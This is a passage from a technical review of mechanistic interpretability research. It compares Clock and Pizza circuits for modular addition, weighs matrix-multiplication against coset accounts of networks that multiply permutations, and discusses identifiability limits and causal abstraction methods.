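This is twice the midpoint from the Pizza algorithm, and the points fill a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on how the phases vary, the points span exactly two dimensions if the phases are equal and four otherwise. Adding the torus's coordinates in pairs flattens it into the disc.

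The Clock algorithm requires a circle at this point, on which position depends only on a+b, and neither shape is that circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. The theorem alone can't establish this, because it assumes a form with no product of a wave in a and a wave in b, which excludes the Clock from the start. The conclusion therefore depends on how well real neurons fit that form. The paper's appendix describes some exceptions in networks with learned attention, where a few neurons also respond to a wave in a+b, the kind of term the Clock needs.

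For the PCA, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used one frequency group from one network of each type, including two models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the network that adds embeddings and in both transformers, the first two components explained more than 99 percent of the variance, as expected for a disc. In the network with side-by-side embeddings, each of the first four components explained about 25 percent, as expected for a torus. The disc in the supposed Clock network is surprising, and it is direct evidence that this network's attention layer doesn't carry out the Clock's multiplication for that frequency.

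The percentages also measure how nearly equal the phases are. If the two phases of a neuron differ by Δ, a fraction sin²(Δ/2) of the variance falls outside the disc. This fraction stays below 1 percent only if the typical difference is less than about 11 degrees, or roughly two of the 59 steps around the circle. If the phases are independent, the fraction averages one half and the four components are equal. Taken literally, the theorem would classify a group with any phase difference as a torus, so in practice whether a group counts as a disc is a matter of degree.

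The disc in the first layer differs from the disc that the Pizza formula predicts for the logits. Pairs with the same sum lie on both sides of the centre in the first layer, but on only one side in Pizza logits. The CKA between the two discs is 0. A network can therefore have a disc in its first layer and still produce Clock-like logits, as Yip and colleagues' network with constant attention did.

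Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the logits formed a ring in both kinds of transformer and in the network that adds embeddings, and something closer to a true circle in the network with side-by-side embeddings. They attribute the ring to the strength of the neurons' responses. In every network except the one with side-by-side embeddings, the summed activations in each frequency group were highest when a = b and fell as a and b moved apart. The Clock network therefore also showed the dependence on a−b that Zhong and colleagues treated as the mark of Pizza.

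An unofficial online summary of the conference version adds CKA scores from Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues. It reports that the first layer scored 0.988 with constant attention and 0.974 with learned attention against an ideal disc, and about 0.69 to 0.70 against an ideal torus. These scores are plausible, since a perfect disc would score 0.707 against a perfect torus. The logits of both transformers scored 0.94 against a circle. A pure Pizza would score 0.81 and a fully corrected one 0.99, so if the figures are right, both transformers lie between the two, at practically the same place.

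### How close the two kinds of network are

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues introduced the phase alignment distribution to compare many networks at once. They trained a network from random starting weights, picked a neuron at random and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. Repeating this produces a distribution over the 59 × 59 grid of pairs. A neuron of the assumed form is most active where both its cosines peak. If its phases are equal, that point lies on the diagonal a = b after adjusting for the neuron's frequency. As a check, they repeated the analysis using the centre of each neuron's activity instead of its peak.

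Their main text mentions 703 trained networks "drawn from our four architectures", which sounds like the total across all four. Two passages in the appendix state that they trained 703 of each architecture, which would make 2,812 in total. The second reading is more likely because it is more specific, it fits other references to thousands of networks, and 703 can't be split evenly among four architectures.

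They measured the distance between distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar points are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples. It is zero if the distributions are identical. The MMD between constant and learned attention is 0.0237 for the peaks and 0.0181 for the centres of activity in the caption of their main plot, but 0.0338 and 0.0210 in the appendix. The following table uses the appendix figures and adds the distances for gradient symmetricity, one of the two measures that Zhong and colleagues designed to separate Clock from Pizza. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

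| Architectures compared | Peaks | Centres of activity | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.0338 | 0.0210 | 0.7750 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.0968 | 0.0583 | 1.2725 |
| Learned attention and added embeddings | 0.1239 | 0.0689 | 0.9688 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.1987 | 0.2126 | 1.3503 |
| Learned attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.1723 | 0.1947 | 1.2360 |

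By the first two measures, the transformers are much closer to each other than to either of the other architectures. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested whether the distributions could be identical by shuffling the architecture labels many times and recalculating the distance. The p-value rounded to 0.0000 for the peaks and was 0.0084 for the centres, so both tests reject equality.

These results are compatible, because with 20,000 points in each sample a test can detect even a slight difference. The p-values may also overstate the evidence, since neurons from the same network are not independent. But failing to find a large difference does not demonstrate equivalence. To demonstrate it, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large a distance they would tolerate, preferably by working out how a given difference in phases affects the logits.

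The two kinds of transformer look less similar under gradient symmetricity. The distance between them is more than half of the largest distance in the column, and the paper's label for it is "very strong difference". The appendix's conclusion that the two are very close under all metrics is therefore hard to accept for this one. Distance irrelevance, the other measure that Zhong and colleagues designed, supports the conclusion better, with a distance of 0.2078 between the transformers compared with 0.7079 or more for every other pair of architectures. The two kinds of transformer probably have similar phases but differ in how their outputs respond to small changes in the embeddings, which gradient symmetricity measures.

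The main text describes both transformers as very similar to the network that adds embeddings, but the appendix calls them "far from vector addition". When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured how far each neuron's centre of activity was from the diagonal, the transformers' results were slightly closer to those of the network with side-by-side embeddings than to those of the network that adds them. This comparison may exaggerate how much the transformers differ from the network that adds embeddings. In that network, a and b pass through the same weights, so every neuron lies exactly on the diagonal, and MMD can be large between a distribution concentrated at zero and one spread slightly around it.

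Comparing Betti numbers extended the analysis to deeper networks, with 100 random seeds for each of one, two and three hidden layers. In the first layer, both transformers and the network that adds embeddings mostly had the Betti numbers of a disc, while the network with side-by-side embeddings had those of a torus. From the second layer onwards, the transformers and the network that adds embeddings had the Betti numbers of either a disc or a circle, and the network with side-by-side embeddings had those of a circle. Learned attention produced somewhat fewer discs in the later layers than constant attention.

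Some networks also had discs in their logits. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute these to the method's difficulty in detecting small holes, and report that this was the cause in every case they checked by hand. The explanation is reasonable. As the distance threshold for joining points rises from zero, a hole of radius R closes at about 1.7R, so a small hole lasts only briefly and resembles noise. But hole size also distinguishes a pure Pizza from a corrected one. When p = 59, the hole's radius is 0.027 of the outer radius in a pure Pizza and more than half of it in a corrected one. As the correction weakens, the hole shrinks until it disappears from the Betti numbers. A wide ring and a perfect circle also have identical Betti numbers, even if the ring's logits depend strongly on a−b. The plot of amplitude against a−b that separates Clock from Pizza would show both effects.

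The workshop paper *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, states the conclusion in its strongest form, that Clock and Pizza circuits are geometrically and topologically equivalent. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention usually have nearly the same disc in their first layer and similar rings in their logits. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, also by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, is more precise. It reports Pizza-like neurons in the first layer of both kinds of network, and Clock-like waves in a+b in the later layers and the logits.

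### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. The proposed algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Modulo 91, for example, 10 is the only number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the cosets share only one number.

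A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so this method doesn't work. McCracken and colleagues therefore replaced cosets with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for some frequency. In the example with seven numbers, where 5 + 4 gives 2, the answer and its two neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 for frequency 1, then 5, 2 and 6 for frequency 2, and 4, 2 and 0 for frequency 3. Only 2 belongs to all three sets. In the approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm, a network uses neurons to pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer for a few frequencies, then adds up those neurons' contributions.

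They also calculated how many frequencies this requires. Suppose the logits are a sum of m equally strong Clock waves with random frequencies, n is the modulus, and δ and ρ are numbers between 0 and 1. The margin exceeds δm with a probability of at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, five frequencies are enough for a margin above 0.5 with 90 percent probability. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues found the same growth in the number of frequencies learned by trained networks with constant attention, learned attention and no attention. Networks with a single hidden layer and one-hot inputs were already known to be an exception, because they learn all the available frequencies. Adding a second layer or a trainable embedding reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

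The other evidence is that replacing every neuron in every layer with fitted simple waves in a and b left accuracy at 100 percent in networks without attention. In transformers this worked only for the first layer, because later layers also contain waves in a+b. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, all architectures favoured frequencies that correspond to exact cosets. However, networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that didn't, which led McCracken and colleagues to replace the exact theorem with an approximate one.

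McCracken and colleagues prove that neurons with sinusoidal inputs activate on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that the proof is simple because their definition is so powerful. An approximate coset can be any stretch of the circle, so every sinusoidal neuron qualifies. The more informative result is the experimental finding that the neurons are sinusoidal and use few frequencies. A lookup table would contradict this account, as would the networks in which Zhong and colleagues found embeddings shaped like lines. But the account is compatible with logits that depend on a−b and with logits that don't, so comparing logits can't test it against Clock or Pizza. The margin calculation assumes Clock logits, so it doesn't apply directly to a pure Pizza network.

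### When two networks count as the same

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of connected points. Programmers can implement it with different data structures, and the compiled programs may look very different. In the same way, the researchers think "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. In a later paper with Moisescu-Pareja as lead author, they deny that the circuits are different at all. Even if they are wrong about that, the circuits could still compute the same features.

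In an appendix, they relate the disagreement to neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Results for modular addition depend on the level of description.

| What is compared | Constant and learned attention | Added and side-by-side embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Same |
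| Approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm | Same | Same |
| Holes in the logits | Mostly the same | Mostly the same |
| Shape of the first layer | Nearly the same | Disc and torus |
| Phases of individual neurons | Close, but not identical | Very different |
| Gradient symmetricity | Different | Very different |

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* formally defines two interpretations as equivalent if the sets of networks that implement them are equivalent. Under this definition, a more abstract interpretation leaves fewer alternatives to choose between, but more weight settings implement it, which makes equivalence harder to establish. The approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm is near the abstract end of the range, and the list of a network's phases is near the concrete end.

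A difference in hidden geometry also doesn't always mean a difference in function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows this mathematically for linear networks. For some solutions to a task, the internal geometry can vary freely while the function stays the same, and RSA scores between these solutions fluctuate unpredictably. RSA tracked function reliably only when additional constraints forced a unique geometry, and two different constraints produced two different geometries for the same function. The torus and the disc may be an example of this, since the architecture determines whether a and b have to share their weights.

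The right level of explanation depends on what the explanation is for. McCracken and colleagues' algorithm is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will learn for a larger modulus, and the distinction between Clock and Pizza doesn't matter there. But that distinction is essential for predicting which pairs a network will get wrong after someone deletes all but one of its frequencies, because a Pizza fails on nearly opposite inputs and a Clock doesn't.

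## Two mechanisms with the same logits: networks that multiply permutations

The Clock and Pizza formulas predict different logits, but for networks that multiply permutations, researchers have proposed two mechanisms that lead to the same logit formula, apart from a constant. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks multiply matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup and concluded that the neurons detect cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup.

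Both teams trained networks to multiply two permutations from S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Each network has separate embeddings for the left and right permutations, a hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and 120 logits. The teams trained each network on 40 percent of the 14,400 possible pairs.

### The case for matrix multiplication

The GCR algorithm turns permutations into matrices, multiplies them and takes a trace, so the logits should be a weighted sum of characters χ(abc⁻¹). Chughtai and colleagues tested this in detail on one network. Its centred logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the character of the standard representation, 0.509 with that of the sign representation, and zero with the other four. Characters of different representations are orthogonal, so the squared correlations add up, and the two together explained 84.8 percent of the variance. The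 loss computed from these two characters alone was 70 percent lower than the network's.

The baseline is again the flat program, which gives all wrong answers the same logit. In S5, the character of a d × d representation explains d²/119 of the variation in that program's logits. The table compares this fraction with the values for the four networks of this type that Chughtai and colleagues list individually. The networks differ only in their random seeds.

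| Representations the network uses | Variance explained | Flat program |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, standard | 84.8% | 14.3% |
| Sign, standard | 59.3% | 14.3% |
| Sign, standard, one 5×5 | 59.9% | 35.3% |
| Sign, standard, standard times sign, one 5×5 | 39.1% | 48.7% |

The detailed study therefore describes the network with by far the best fit. In the last network, the characters explain less of the variance than they would for a flat program, so the fit alone does not support GCR there. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the unexplained variance to ReLU neurons, which can only approximate the multiplication and so leave other terms in the logits.

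The weights of the main network also fit the algorithm. Its embeddings use only 17 of 120 possible directions, 16 for the entries of the 4×4 standard matrices and one for the sign. Of the hidden neurons, 119 respond only to the standard representation, seven respond only to the sign, and two are never active. When Chughtai and colleagues deleted the directions that carry the standard matrix of ab, the loss rose from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Deleting the directions for the separate matrices of a and b had no effect. Replacing the relevant hidden activity with the exact matrix entries of ab lowered the original loss to 7.00 × 10⁻⁷.

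They also recovered the standard matrices of ab from the hidden layer with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. But they first projected the hidden activity onto the functions that these 16 matrix entries span, which left only mixtures of the entries. A change of coordinates then recovers the entries exactly, provided that none is missing. The result shows that the hidden layer contains information about the matrix of ab, but not that the network computed it by multiplication.

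Chughtai and colleagues could show the multiplication itself only for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. If x and y are the signs of a and b, four neurons are enough:

ReLU(x+y) + ReLU(−x−y) − ReLU(x−y) − ReLU(y−x) = 2xy

This identity also holds if x or y is 0, so a network could in principle use it to multiply larger matrices whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1. But multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 products, or 256 neurons at four neurons per product, and the network has only 119. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the network uses a more efficient method, such as Strassen's algorithm, but that algorithm would still take 49 products, or 196 neurons.

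### A neuron that tests one coset

Stander and colleagues found their alternative by plotting a histogram of the left permutation's contribution to one neuron. The contribution took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a subgroup with 20 elements. They then searched all 156 subgroups of S5 for the one whose cosets best accounted for each neuron. They calculated a score by adding up the variances within the cosets and dividing by the total variance. For the neuron in the histogram, the score fell from 2.96 after 100,000 training steps to less than 10⁻⁵ after 130,000. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on permutations of six objects, more than 99.2 percent of neurons scored below 1, most of them below 10⁻⁶. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

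Chughtai and colleagues had seen signs of this pattern. In a two-dimensional plot of their network's embeddings, the permutations clustered into cosets of a subgroup with 12 elements. They hesitated to draw strong conclusions from this, because the subgroup varied between runs and the plotting method is partly random.

The most common coset neurons deal with where a permutation sends one particular place. Let ab mean applying b first and then a. The 24 permutations that leave place 5 alone form a subgroup, and the permutations that send 5 to 1 form one of its cosets. Stander and colleagues give values for a neuron that tests whether ab is in this coset. (They describe it as the set of permutations that send 1 to 5, which is correct if the left permutation acts first.)

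| Place | Contribution of a, if a sends this place to 1 | Contribution of b, if b sends 5 to this place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

If b sends 5 to 2 and a sends 2 to 1, the contributions are −2 and 2, and they cancel. If a sends 4 to 1 instead, they add up to −4. In general, if b sends 5 to k and a sends j to 1, the sum is 2(k − j). It is zero only if k = j, which is exactly when ab sends 5 to 1.

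Because of the ReLU, this neuron also outputs zero when k is less than j. A second neuron with all signs reversed is positive in those cases. Together the two neurons output 2|k − j|, which is positive whenever ab does not send 5 to 1. The output weights then lower the logits of the 24 candidates that send 5 to 1, relative to the other 96. With one such test for each of the 25 pairs of places, the network can identify ab without multiplying any matrices.

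### Counting agreements gives the character

Suppose each test subtracts 1 from the logit of every candidate it rules out and leaves the others unchanged. A candidate c then loses 1 for each place where c and ab differ, so its logit is the number of places where they agree, minus 5.

This number is also a character. If ab and c both send place i to place m, then c⁻¹ sends m back to i and ab sends i to m, so abc⁻¹ leaves m fixed. Conversely, every fixed point of abc⁻¹ comes from a place on which ab and c agree. The standard character, as mentioned earlier, is the number of fixed points minus one. (The trace of the 5×5 permutation matrix counts the fixed points, and the standard representation is what remains of that matrix after splitting off a 1×1 block that always equals 1.) Therefore

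places where ab and c agree = fixed points of abc⁻¹ = 1 + χ_standard(abc⁻¹)

| Places where ab and c agree | Standard character | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 45 |
| 0 | −1 | 44 |

Counting shared cosets and multiplying matrices thus predict the same logits up to a constant, which centring removes. A perfect fit to the standard character would support both mechanisms equally. The same is true for the sign character, because a check that returns 1 when ab and c have the same parity and 0 otherwise equals (1 + χ_sign(abc⁻¹))/2.

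The hidden layer is ambiguous in the same way. One entry of the permutation matrix of ab records whether ab sends 5 to 1, so a layer that tests all 25 pairs of places contains the whole matrix. Chughtai and colleagues could therefore have extracted the matrix, or destroyed the network's performance by deleting it, even if the network had never multiplied anything.

Real coset neurons, however, are not clean switches. In the example above, the output is 2 if k and j are neighbours and 8 if they are 1 and 5. If all 25 tests use these values, the logit of c is

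−2 · Σ_k |π(k) − k|, where π = a⁻¹cb⁻¹

For the right answer, π is the identity and the logit is 0. The logit is −4 for a candidate where π swaps places 1 and 2, and −16 for one where π swaps places 1 and 5, although the standard character gives both the same logit. The character explains only 53 percent of the variance in these logits. Choosing other values for the five places can raise this to at most 57 percent.

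These figures could explain the poor fits. Chughtai and colleagues also trained two transformers that used only the sign and standard representations, and the characters explained 59 percent of the variance in each, as in the second network of the first table. Coset tests with a single set of values, plus a small contribution from the sign neurons, would produce about the same percentage. The network where the characters explained 84.8 percent would need tests with several sets of values, whose deviations from the character partly cancel. This is only an inference from summary figures, but it suggests the variance a formula leaves unexplained may contain evidence about the mechanism.

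### Interventions on 128 networks

Stander and colleagues changed their 128 S5 networks in several ways to test the coset account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined the two accounts into one in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They also made the same changes to 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only 0. Networks trained on it can't use coset circuits, so any result that also appears in them is not specific to cosets.

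| Change | S5 accuracy | S5 loss | Modulo 53 accuracy | Modulo 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Flip the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Flip the sign of the right embedding | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |

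Swapping the left and right embeddings sends each one through the weights meant for the other. The coset account predicts that the network will then fail, because the two embeddings store different kinds of cosets. The simplest version of GCR predicts that the network will compute ba instead of ab. Accuracy should then be 5.8 percent, the share of pairs in S5 that give the same result in either order. The observed accuracy is 1 percent, which is close to guessing. But GCR also allows the network to store the matrices for a and b in different coordinates, and swapping them would then also make the network fail. The swap fails modulo 53 too, where order makes no difference to the answer.

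Flipping one sign stops matching contributions from cancelling, so the coset account predicts wrong answers. With the values in the example, the right answer gets the lowest possible logit. GCR predicts the same thing more directly, because negating the matrix of a negates the product, which reverses the sign of every logit and puts the right answer last. The losses of about 22 fit both predictions, since guessing would give only 4.79. If both signs are flipped, matching contributions cancel again under the coset account, and the two minus signs cancel in the product under GCR. All of these results are therefore consistent with GCR.

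Stander and colleagues count the absolute value result as evidence against GCR. They argue that a ReLU neuron does not distinguish a match from a negative sum, whereas the absolute value does. They describe the lower loss as a strange property that GCR does not predict. GCR gives no prediction until someone specifies how the neurons multiply, but the four-neuron identity for signs gives one. Since ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2 and the u/2 parts cancel in that identity, replacing ReLU with the absolute value exactly doubles the product. In any network that multiplies with such groups of neurons, the replacement would double the logits, which would lower the loss if the network is accurate.

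Wu and colleagues explain the result for coset-like circuits in the same way, because the u/2 parts cancel there too. The size of the drop supports this explanation. Ten wrong answers are a single swap away from the right one. If these ten have equally high logits, doubling all logits should reduce the loss to a tenth of its square, or about 3.9 × 10⁻¹³. The measured loss is 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. The agreement may be partly luck, since the losses are averages over many networks and other wrong answers contribute.

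Finally, Stander and colleagues added random noise to the hidden neurons' inputs. Accuracy fell to 88 percent when the noise was centred on 1, but only to 98 percent when it was centred on −1. The coset account predicts this difference, because raising an input of zero switches on a neuron that should be off, while GCR makes no particular prediction. But Wu and colleagues found the same pattern modulo 53, with accuracies of 50 and 83 percent.

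The interventions could have refuted the coset account and didn't, but they don't favour it over GCR. The individual neurons are better evidence for cosets. Almost every neuron is constant on cosets, and GCR doesn't explain why, since a general mixture of entries from the standard matrices takes many different values. The output weights also support the coset account. Neurons that test the same coset had output weights with an average correlation of 0.81, while neurons that test cosets of related subgroups had an average of about zero, even though they often use the same representation.

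The coset account is also incomplete. Membership in the cosets of most subgroups involves several representations, but each neuron uses only one, and Stander and colleagues say they can't explain why. Later theoretical work gives part of the answer. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) predicts that networks with polynomial activations learn the representations one after another. He and colleagues proved that squaring neurons settle on one representation. Their proof also shows that each neuron's coefficients for that representation form a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of a single row. Such a neuron depends on the representation along only one direction, but it need not be constant on cosets.

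### Finding a change on which the mechanisms disagree

A few lines of algebra would have shown in advance that the sign flips couldn't distinguish between the two accounts. Before measuring anything, a researcher should list the mechanisms that imply the proposed formula, write down the result expected under each one for every planned intervention, and look for an intervention where the expected results differ. This requires describing each mechanism specifically enough to derive a prediction from it. The four-neuron identity is specific enough for the absolute value test, but "the neurons multiply the matrices" is not.

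Halving the left embedding would be more informative than flipping its sign. Under matrix multiplication, this would halve all the logits, so the network should still answer correctly, with half the margin. The four-neuron identity implies the same result, because it still holds when x is halved.

A coset circuit should respond differently, because contributions of 4 and −4 become 2 and −4 and no longer cancel. With the values in the example, the right answer then ties with the candidate for which π swaps places 1 and 2 and places 4 and 5. The sign neurons can't break the tie, because two swaps make an even permutation. Other values would produce ties at other scales, so the researcher should first read the values from the network and then shrink the embedding gradually. The network is multiplying if the margins shrink in proportion, and testing cosets if some of them reach zero early.

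## What outputs leave undetermined, and how to test it

The coset dispute is one case of a general limit. Even if a researcher knows a network's output probabilities for every possible input, more than one mechanism could have produced them. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two networks. One has four noisy units that feed back into each other, and the other passes its input along a chain with no feedback. Two steps after the input, both give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so a researcher can't distinguish them by setting the input and reading that output, however many trials they run. If the researcher records a single unit inside the network, the evidence favours the true network by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

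A general theorem limits how quickly experiments can establish a claim about a mechanism. Let D be the information per trial that the best available experiment gives against the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. If D is zero, no amount of data from the available experiments can establish the claim, so a different kind of measurement is needed. Otherwise, establishing it with an error rate of at most α takes at least log(1/α)/D trials on average.

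### Counting the changes a mechanism permits

In Lžičař's version of addition modulo 7, the right answer has a probability of 0.77 and each wrong answer about 0.04. A lookup table and a shared rule can both output exactly these probabilities, but they permit different numbers of independent changes. The table stores seven logits for each of the 49 input pairs. Adding a constant to all seven logits for a pair does not change any probability, so the table permits six independent changes per pair, or 49 × 6 = 294 in total. The shared rule stores only seven logits, one for each value of c − a − b modulo 7, so it permits six independent changes for the same reason. For addition modulo p, Lžičař's counts are p²(p − 1) for the table and p − 1 for the rule.

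The rule's count is a special case of a theorem about mechanisms that share computation through a symmetry. The researcher groups the combinations of inputs and answer that the symmetry can turn into one another, counts the groups, and subtracts the number of groups that the inputs form alone. In modular addition, shifting a by s, b by t and the answer c by s + t leaves c − a − b unchanged. For p = 7, the 343 combinations therefore fall into seven groups, one for each value of c − a − b. Shifts can turn any input pair into any other, so the inputs form one group, and the count is 7 − 1 = 6.

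These counts depend on which changes are permitted, but not on unused or duplicated parameters. One of Lžičař's trained networks had a count of 294 when all its weights could vary freely, and 6 when he kept only the changes that all inputs share. The choice of which changes to permit is a hypothesis about the mechanism, and he proposes testing it against an intervention.

### Predicting the response to an intervention

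The researcher first lists the internal quantities that the proposed mechanism allows to vary separately, and measures how a tiny change in each one changes the logits. The researcher then performs an intervention chosen for other reasons, such as deleting a component. They find the combination of measured effects that best reproduces the network's response on some of the inputs, and use that combination to predict the response on the remaining inputs. The score is the size of the prediction error divided by the size of the actual response. A score of 0 means the prediction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than predicting no change.

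Lžičař tried this method in the comparison with random directions described earlier. He used two transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that converts written programs into networks. Both programs detect a b that comes directly after an a. One uses a single joint rule, while the other checks the previous and current letters separately and combines the results. Their outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters, so comparing those outputs can't distinguish the programs.

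He examined four intermediate computations, one in the direct program and three in the other. The correct candidate for each was a pair of directions in the network's internal state, with separately adjustable strengths. The intervention deleted both directions and changed 17 of the 98 outputs. The correct pairs scored 0 apart from rounding, while the best random pairs scored between 0.009 and 0.058, depending on the computation. Every other pair of directions that the compiler had named scored at least 0.67.

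The correct pairs' perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because deleting two directions sets their strengths to zero, which is one of the changes that the correct candidate permits. Its prediction could have failed only if the logits had responded nonlinearly. The trial does show that the named alternatives fail badly.

Every random pair tied with the correct one on the final outputs. The test also failed in three of the four intermediate computations when Lžičař let each candidate mix its two directions in any way, instead of only changing their strengths. In each of those three, at least 99.8 percent of the random pairs tied with the correct one. Allowing more kinds of change can therefore make a wrong mechanism indistinguishable from the right one.

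The compiler supplied both the correct directions and the intervention. Nobody has these for a trained network, so researchers would need other evidence to decide which candidates to test. Lžičař presents the method as a way to evaluate proposed mechanisms and doesn't claim that it can discover them.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, a more widely used framework, compares the effects of replacing a whole intermediate value in the algorithm and in the network. It describes both as sets of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from others. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same outcome as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

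*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task on two pairs of symbols. The answer is yes if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then checks whether B₁ and B₂ agree. In a network the paper describes, two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the first pair matches, and only one is zero if it doesn't, so the two neurons together represent B₁.

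An interchange intervention tests this reading. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair is equal and the second isn't, so the answer is no. The researcher then runs the network on an input with an unequal first pair, such as (0, 1, 0, 0), and copies the values of the two neurons into the first run. In the algorithm, both pairs now count as unequal and the answer becomes yes, so the network's answer should also change to yes if the reading is right. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

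This measure has the same weakness as answer agreement, because it considers only the highest logit. For modular addition, a researcher could instead predict all the logits after a swap. Suppose a Clock network stores a separate point for a + b at each key frequency. Copying the point for frequency k from another pair (a′, b′) should replace the wave α_k·cos(w_k(a+b−c)) with α_k·cos(w_k(a′+b′−c)) and leave the other waves unchanged.

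Trained networks seldom store each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of neurons worked for a network trained on the four-symbol task, but rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer revealed the algorithm. Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation. It rotates the layer, swaps some of the new coordinates between two inputs and rotates back, then adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

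### When the translation does the computing

The general definition of causal abstraction allows translations other than rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different states in each layer, and that for every possible answer, each layer has some state that leads to it.

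If every input has its own hidden state, a flexible enough translation from hidden states to the algorithm's variables can identify the input and compute any variable from it. After a swap, the inverse translation can select a hidden state that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The translation then carries out the algorithm, and the network needs little more than a distinct state for each input and some state that produces each answer.

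Sutter and colleagues show that such translations can be learned in practice. Their task was indirect object identification, in which a language model completes text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With nonlinear translations, this algorithm reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, accuracy with a complex translation was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

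Linear translations followed the model's own performance much more closely, which is a reason to prefer them. But even they sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also add something that isn't in the model. The most useful control was to train the translation on one set of names and test it on another. The nonlinear translation failed this test. This control, combined with a run on an untrained network, would catch many false alignments. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear translations when there is reason to think a network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity.

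Even with a small translation, a system can match an algorithm whose steps it doesn't carry out in the usual sense. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the four-symbol task with only two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair is equal, and D₂ is the final answer, computed from all four symbols at once. No variable stores whether the second pair is equal, but it is equal exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree. If the translation defines B₂ as whether D₁ and D₂ agree, the circuit matches the two-step algorithm under every intervention. However, changing B₁ on its own requires rewriting the function that computes D₂, not just overwriting a value. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, and argue that researchers should think about the choice of class in terms of generalisation and prediction.

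Agreement under interventions also doesn't show where a network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. To show this, the researcher has to assign each variable in the algorithm to a separate part of the network.

### How many explanations fit one network

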